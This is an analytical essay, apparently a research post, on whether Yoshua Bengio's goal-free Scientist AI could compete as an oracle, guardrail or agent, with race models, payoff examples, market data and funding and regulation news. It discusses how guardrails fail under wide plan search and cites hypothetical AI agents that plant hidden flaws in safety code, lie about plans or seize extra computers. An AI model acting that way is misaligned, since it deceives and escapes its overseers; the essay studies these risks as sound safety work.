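If $c = 1$, the first answerer's user gains 600 units and the second's gains 450, or 500 by acting on all of its answers. The two answerers are equal at about $c = 1.9$, so the second, which has the lower score, is the better choice once a mistake loses about twice as much as a right answer gains. If a mistake loses ten times as much as a right answer gains, the first user loses 1,200 units and the second gains 225.

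The example favors the oracle because the first answerer's confidence carries no information. Real models tend to be right more often when they sound more confident. A user with a long record of a model's past answers can also correct for its overconfidence. If the model was right 70% of the time when it claimed 95% confidence, the user can read 95% as 70%. Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if developers use a proper scoring rule as the reward. An oracle's calibration therefore gives it the clearest advantage on unusual questions with no track record, where users have to rely on how the system works.

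Auditable reasons help in similar cases. A chemist who receives a forecast of 0.3 for a drug could find from the Explainer's intermediate statements that the forecast depends on a claim about liver toxicity. If she happened to know of an unpublished experiment that contradicts the claim, she could ask for a new forecast that takes it into account. She couldn't do that with a bare probability from a somewhat more accurate model. But the 2025 paper concedes that some of the system's best predictions will be intuitive and hard to explain fully, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without working through the equations. Reinforcement-trained models also write out reasons, and a busy reader may not notice whether those reasons actually produced the answer.

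An oracle would also have to suggest good experiments. Earlier critics thought this was where agents would win, and the 2025 paper describes a way to train a generator of experiments without a laboratory:

1. The generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system picks a theory at random, favouring theories that explain the existing data well.
3. It simulates the result that the experiment would have if this theory were true.
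4. From many such cases, a second network learns to estimate how much each experiment would reveal, and the generator learns to propose the more revealing ones more often.

The method can only choose among theories the system already has. If they are all wrong, the experiments it suggests will distinguish between wrong theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They propose giving the system all existing human theories, so that it won't overlook any published idea. That would make it a very useful assistant, but a rival better at inventing theories could be worth much more, even if it were wrong more often, because scientists can test a new idea before relying on it.

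In some fields, prediction alone has already been enough. The 2025 paper's best-known example is protein structure prediction, where a specialised system with no agency made great progress. Its predictions are useful because biologists already know which question to ask and what to do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest building similar narrow systems from a more general Scientist AI. These systems would compete with other specialised tools, which may also have been trained without reinforcement learning.

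The case for accepting weaker answers is strongest in AI safety research. An untrusted agent that helps to design a more powerful AI might suggest code with a hidden flaw that serves its own aims. A high score on ordinary research tasks would not rule this out, because the agent could do honest work on all of them and still cheat on this one. In a comment on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a forum user called Linch imagined asking a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a given safety strategy would end in disaster and getting the answer 88.5%. Such an answer could be valuable even if a less trustworthy system had more knowledge of AI.

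A goal-free answerer would still have to be informative. Few experiments bear directly on how a superintelligent system would behave, so an honest Predictor might give every strategy a probability of success near 50%. That would fairly summarize the evidence but wouldn't help anyone choose a strategy. A safety researcher can accept an answerer that is less knowledgeable than its rivals, but its answers must help distinguish good plans from bad ones.

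### From predictor to agent

The most demanding job is to be the core of an agent. The software around the Predictor would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then carry out one of the better actions. This looks like a reversal, because the Scientist AI's lack of agency was long its main attraction. On his website, Bengio once described the aim as a "completely non-agentic" AI without memory or any lasting internal state. The 2025 paper says that anyone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question, and that its designers want to avoid this when they use it as an oracle.

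The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, dated 12 March 2026, describes a purely non-agentic system and suggests that a public version might refuse questions about what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 16 April, Bengio said that the next step after the guardrail was an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. He had been working on it recently and had not said much about it in public. By July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) listed agentic extensions among the organisation's current research. The guardrail remains the more familiar use, and was still the main one in Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

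Demand for agents explains much of this. Bengio introduced the new plan by saying that the world is demanding and building agents, and asked how a predictor without goals would help with that. 80000_Hours said this demand was the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI until the plan changed. In his comment, Linch gave the extreme example of two armies, one with a system that advises soldiers where to aim and the other with a system that aims and fires by itself. The second army has an advantage even if both systems have the same knowledge.

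But the idea of building an agent is older than the change of emphasis, so demand isn't the whole explanation. The 2025 paper questioned whether a guardrail could guarantee safety if it had to control an agent with hidden goals. It said stronger guarantees would probably require limits on how developers build the agent itself, and suggested starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent. It also argued that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. Bengio's mathematical work in the months before the interview made him more optimistic about such guarantees, which presumably affected the timing. Demand probably made the agent a priority, but the guardrail's weakness against a hostile agent gave him a separate safety reason to build it.

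### Why a separate guardrail isn't enough

An agent that searches for the best plan puts much more pressure on a guardrail than an agent that occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an agent considers 10,000 plans. A hundred of them would cause serious harm, and these also happen to be the plans most likely to achieve the goal. The guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans and makes its mistakes independently. The agent takes the most promising plan that passes, so it will choose a harmful one if even one gets through. The probability of that is

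$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A guardrail that misses only one harmful plan in 100 would therefore fail in almost two out of three cases. For this to happen, the agent only has to search widely and prefer plans that work. It doesn't need to be hostile or even know that the guardrail exists.

Bengio's answer is to train the agent and its guardrail together. The same neural network would answer questions about how likely the agent should be to take an action and how likely the action is to cause harm. Because the developers control both parts, they can stop the agent from learning to favour actions whose harm the guardrail can't judge well. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of success and an estimated 0.1% chance of harm, with an upper limit of 0.2%. Another has a 95% chance of success and an estimated 0.05% chance of harm, but the network is so unsure of this estimate that the upper limit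 is 5%. An agent that compares only the central estimates will take the second plan, but joint training should teach it to take the first.

If this caution caught nine out of ten of the harmful plans that the guardrail would otherwise have missed, the probability of choosing a harmful one would fall from 63% to about 10%. That is still too high for a system that makes thousands of such choices. The method also works less well if the network's uncertainty estimates don't reflect the gaps in its knowledge. A network with a poor understanding of financial fraud, for example, could both underestimate the harm and assign high confidence to that estimate. Joint training also removes an advantage of the separate guardrail, which didn't share the agent's training.

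Bengio says the formal guarantee doesn't depend on these uncertainty estimates, although they should help in practice. As with the Predictor, he expects the guarantee to come from the rarity of dangerous networks and from training that pushes the agent away from harmful behaviour.

### Near-frontier compute

The agent can tolerate a much smaller capability penalty than the guardrail can, because it competes directly with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Small differences in quality add up over a long task. If all 50 steps of a job must succeed, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish 61% of the time, and one that gets 98% right will finish 36% of the time. Good error correction would narrow this gap, but noticing errors is also a skill that takes practice.

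The agent also has to know about everything its users might ask it to do, so it can't save compute by specialising. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would "for sure" need a network about as large as the best existing ones and similar compute to train it. He said his nonprofit, LawZero, couldn't afford this and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions are enough to prove the concept but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He expects the agent to take years rather than months to build.

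Asking the Predictor about every possible action would also take a lot of computation. If the software compared 100 actions at each of 50 steps and asked one question about success and one about harm for each action, a single job would need 10,000 answers. A network that has learned to suggest good actions avoids most of this computation, which is another reason to train a policy (the part that picks actions) instead of relying on questions alone.

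### Does the original danger come back?

Wiblin raised an old criticism of the Scientist AI, that it would be too easy to turn into an agent. Anyone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. The new plan does this on purpose. A critic may therefore think it brings back the danger the oracle was meant to avoid and makes it worse, because people might trust the result more.

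The 2025 paper gives this worry some support. It says that asking the system for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even if nobody rewarded the system, because picking the plans most likely to succeed may closely resemble maximising a reward. If the surest way to finish a project on time includes taking over extra computers, an honest Predictor will give that plan a high probability of success. An agent that picks plans by that probability will then take over the computers, even though the Predictor has no goal of acquiring them.

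Bengio replies that he can preserve the Predictor's safety properties in the agent. People would choose the agent's goals openly, and every action would have to meet a safety goal as well as the user's. The Predictor would have no aims of its own, so it would have no reason to hide that a plan involves taking over computers. This is an advantage over an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which might have picked up unwanted goals and might lie about its plans. In the example, the guardrail would have an honest description of the plan and would only need to recognise the plan as harmful.

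So the reply deals fairly well with hidden goals, but less well with explicit goals that are badly specified. Somebody has to define the harm that the agent must avoid. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one for the Predictor, because nothing in its training searches for ways around the definition. But an agent that compares thousands of plans does search for them, even if nobody intends it to. The Predictor can help by considering several interpretations of "harm" and rejecting any plan that is bad under even one plausible interpretation, but this again makes the agent more cautious and less useful.

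It is also unclear how joint training fits with consequence-invariance, which forbids rewarding the Predictor even for the *predicted* effects of its answers. A policy needs to learn which actions lead to good results. It could perhaps learn this by answering questions such as "given that the goal was achieved safely, which action did the agent take?" Training would then still reward only accurate answers about fixed data. But the finished policy would choose actions much as a reward-maximising agent does, and its developers would have to show that the network's other answers were unaffected.

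The published bound on dangerous Predictors covers only a system that answers questions or withholds its answers. The 2026 paper and LawZero's announcement both leave safety cases for agents to future work. Until someone publishes and tests such a case, the agent lacks both the oracle's safety argument and a record of competing with ordinary agents.

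## Would developers and users choose a safer answerer that is weaker or dearer?

An oracle could be good enough for a job and still go unused. According to the first half of premise 4, developers and users will take the better answerer whenever they have a choice. Developers choose under competition, which a simple model can describe. The best evidence of how users choose is what they already buy.

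### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

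A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all teams choose the same $s$ and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. In return, it adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

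$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s = 1$ if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Extra rivals and extra enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger $\mu$ increases it, because skill then matters more than skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everybody's. For $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

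| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes things worse in every row, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. In the last column, the leader's safety depends only on its lead, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, and the leader chooses exactly that much safety. With full enmity ($e = 1$), the leader's safety equals its lead.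 Today's developers are probably closest to the last column, since anyone can look up their models' test scores.

In the model, complete safety always costs one unit of score. To include a capability penalty, let complete safety cost $d$ months of progress instead, and let the teams' capabilities range over $m$ months. Dividing everything by $d$ gives the original model with $\mu = m/d$. When nobody knows any capabilities, the teams then choose complete safety if

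$$d \le \frac{m}{en}.$$

With a range of 12 months and full enmity, two teams would accept a penalty of up to 6 months, but five would accept only 2.4. Halving the enmity doubles both figures. An oracle's builder can't do much about the number of rivals or their enmity, but can try to reduce $d$. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend directing research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little.

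In the model, the winner takes everything, whereas in reality several companies can sell answers at once. More importantly, every team in the model knows how dangerous its choices are. A real developer may not believe that reinforcement learning produces dangerous goals, and would then see no reason to accept a weaker or more expensive answerer.

### Two developers and a capability penalty

The calculation is different when two developers compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they share a market worth 100 units a year. Each can use reinforcement learning or a safer, goal-free method whose answers are $d$ months behind. If both use the same method, they earn 50 each. If they use different methods, the safer developer loses 5 units to the other for each month of lag. Each developer that uses reinforcement learning also causes accidents with an expected cost of 40 units, of which it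 pays 20 and the public pays the rest.

With a penalty of six months, the developers earn these amounts (A's earnings first):

| | B uses the safer method | B uses reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the safer method | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| A uses reinforcement learning | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns 10 units more with reinforcement learning, and the same is true for B. They both use it and earn 30 each, although they would earn 50 each if they both stayed with the safer method. In general, a developer gains $5d - 20$ by switching to reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the penalty in months. Both switch if the penalty exceeds four months and voluntarily keep the safer method if it is below four.

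Liability law would raise this threshold to eight months if it made developers pay the full 40 units for accidents. Courts would have to trace the harm to a developer that could afford to pay for it, and that probably wouldn't be possible for the largest disasters. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments could use liability to make investment in his kind of safety profitable even in the short term.

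A rule that binds both developers works much like liability. Suppose it forbids reinforcement learning, and offenders face a 50% chance of a 30-unit fine. This adds 15 units to the expected cost of using reinforcement learning, and the threshold becomes seven months. With a penalty of six months, both developers should welcome the rule, because it raises their earnings from 30 to 50. But if a third developer operates in a country without the rule, customers can switch to it for better answers.

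Buyers who pay extra for trustworthiness can keep the safer method in use in a niche even after it has lost the main market. Suppose some banks will spend an extra 20 units, but only on answers from the safer method. If both developers use it, they split the banks' money and earn 60 each, so one of them will switch only if the penalty exceeds six months. The other then gets all the banks' money and earns $70 - 5d$, where $d$ is the penalty in months. This is more than the 30 it would earn by switching too, as long as the penalty is below eight months. Between six and eight months, then, one developer serves the banks with the safer method and the other serves most of the rest of the market.

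The threshold depends on developers' beliefs as well as the facts. A developer that expects to lose only 5 units to accidents will drop the safer method when the penalty exceeds one month.

### What users have chosen

Nobody has yet sold a goal-free answerer close to the frontier, so the evidence about users is indirect. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 300 models. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the year. Users moved quickly to models with stronger reasoning although they could have kept using others, as premise 4 predicts.

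But this figure counts tokens, so it doesn't show how many people prefer reasoning models for ordinary questions. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to over 50% during the same year. Coding requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, so one of them can count as much as dozens of short questions. Many of the models outside the reasoning group had also received some reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't compare users of models trained that way with users of base models.

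Users also did not simply pick the strongest model. The reasoning model with the most traffic in late 2025 was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the Grok model's rise partly to its price. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached about a third of all tokens.

Open-weight models are a useful test of how large a capability gap buyers will accept, because they trail the best closed models by a fairly steady amount. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60%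 as much.

Many buyers evidently accept this trade-off. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March.

A discount can only make up for so much weakness in a model. Cloutier and colleagues claim that newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, but that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. The claim about R1 is an exaggeration, since DeepSeek's models were the most used open models on OpenRouter, but there may be some truth in it, because more than half of open-model traffic there was roleplay. OpenRouter's smallest open models also lost share to larger ones, although people often run small models on their own machines, where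 OpenRouter can't count them. Buyers seem to care about price only once a model can do the job, though for many jobs a model from three months ago is good enough.

An oracle would be in a worse position than these open models, which are weaker than the leading models but cheap. If it made up for lost training with extra computation, it would be expensive as well as weaker. Its builder would have to rely on buyers paying for trust, and there is very little evidence that they would. Aubakirova and colleagues say that proprietary models still set the standard for reliability, especially in regulated industries and large companies. These models are also the strongest, so customers who care about reliability have not had to give up quality for it. Some users do accept weaker models for reasons other than price, but often because those models have fewer content filters, and an oracle that withholds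 risky answers wouldn't attract those users.

None of these users could have bought an answerer with a safety argument like the Scientist AI's, so their choices don't show how much they would value one. Wiblin asked Bengio whether a safer but less capable model could find customers in banking or the military, where companies hesitate to use today's agents. Bengio thought the early versions would probably be used there first, and that reliability would attract more kinds of customers as agents spread. This is the niche from the payoff example. It is plausible, but its size is unknown, and a small niche might not pay for a model that costs billions to train.

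So far, users have accepted a capability gap of several months in exchange for a lower price. We don't yet know whether they would accept the same gap at a higher price.

### Why companies haven't tried it

Wiblin argued that companies would already be investing in the Scientist AI if it were really more capable. Bengio answered that they lack attention more than money. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies are in a kind of "code red", putting everything into small improvements to their current approach. Trying a different approach would take people and code as well as money. In the payoff example, a developer would need these resources to switch even if the safer method were no less capable.

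Wiblin suggested another good reason why the leaders might hold back. If a leading company moves 20% of its staff to a new method and the method fails, it falls behind its main competitor. A company that is far behind has less to lose and could leap ahead. If first place is worth 50 units and a trailing company's position is worth 5, staking everything on the new method is worthwhile for that company when its chance of reaching first place is above 10%. The leader already has its 50 units, so it would mostly be risking a loss.

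This makes the leaders' lack of interest even weaker evidence against the Scientist AI. It would be more worrying if the trailing companies also ignored it. Bengio found Wiblin's idea plausible but didn't name a candidate. Trailing companies have had only a few months to study Bengio's mathematics, without any capability results. If good results appear and still no struggling company tries the method, Wiblin's objection will be much stronger.

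Bengio expects a guardrail to be easier to adopt because it can be added to existing systems without a big overhaul. The company keeps its agent and pays for a second model to check it. The first half of premise 4 hardly applies here, because nobody has to give up the better answerer to use the safer one.

### What LawZero can afford

LawZero can do some of the work itself. At the time of the interview in April 2026, it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. The Gates Foundation gave it a major grant, according to The Logic. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the Scientist AI, but did not say how much.

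The much larger sum from Canada and Germany followed on 16 September. News reports gave the amount as C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of *up to* C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

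LawZero's funding should cover the proof of concept Bengio has in mind, which would use small models and a fine-tuned guardrail. LawZero would still need a company or several governments to pay for an answerer that could compete with the best ones.

### Voluntary delay

Anything that makes the race less intense should let developers accept a larger penalty. Anthropic offered the clearest recent example in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and adding that no safety incident prompted it.

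This is evidence against the strongest version of premise 4, in which no developer ever gives up speed for safety. It also fits the race model fairly well, since a leader can delay for safety by about as long as its lead, but not much longer. Six weeks is short, however, compared with the lag an oracle might have.

The six-week delay may have even less effect than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout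 the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. These are medians of very wide distributions. A delay of that length is similar to the gap between open and closed models, so it could help an oracle's builder catch up. But the builder would have to keep working at full speed during the delay, which it couldn't do if its own research depended on the same new models.

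In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also describes how safer practices can spread without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company. LawZero isn't in the lead, but if a leading company adopted its guardrail and recruits or customers cared, the others might follow. But changing how a company trains its main model would cost far more than adopting the practices companies have copied so far.

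### Regulation

Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also supports embedded evaluators. Lifland favours stricter measures. He would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research and seek an agreement with China to slow down, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

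These measures apply in the same way to a reasoning model and a goal-free system such as the Scientist AI, but they could affect the two differently. A regulator that can block dangerous models may be more willing to approve a design with a strong safety argument. This could help the Scientist AI, but only if the regulator accepts a theorem that depends on quantities nobody can measure directly. A limit on computing power could have the opposite effect, because it hurts a method that needs more computation to reach the same quality.

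Bengio hopes that evidence of a safe, competitive AI will lead to regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind other countries. If someone demonstrated such an AI, governments could demand similar safety from everyone without that fear. This seems right, but only if the capability penalty is already small. If it is large, a country that imposes the rule alone falls behind, just as a single developer does in the payoff example.

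### A coalition of countries

To address that problem, Bengio proposes a coalition of countries that would develop advanced AI together. Its members would promise to build AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. The coalition would start with democracies and verify that every member keeps to the agreement. A government that funds safe AI as a public good doesn't need to keep winning customers, so it can tolerate a larger lag than a company can.

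Wiblin thought that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia would struggle to beat the leading companies with the same methods, but might have a chance with a different one. Bengio agreed and added that more reliable AI would give them something to bargain with. He thought a group of ten governments could withstand one bad member, but Wiblin pointed out that the members could work together to oppress other countries, or that one of them could seize control. Bengio replied that their contract would have to be clear about their mission and commitments, which is one reason to start with democracies. The coalition would also have to tolerate being behind any country that stayed outside it, which would be difficult if the members feared that country's military.

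Canada and Germany have taken a small step in this direction. In February, they named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026), and the joint funding followed in September. This funding is the only measure discussed here that directly supports a goal-free design. But the alliance also aims to make its members less dependent on foreign technology, and an ordinary language model can serve that purpose too. In November, the two countries' ministers discussed building on their investment in LawZero and their support for Cohere, a Canadian company that sells conventional language models (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026).
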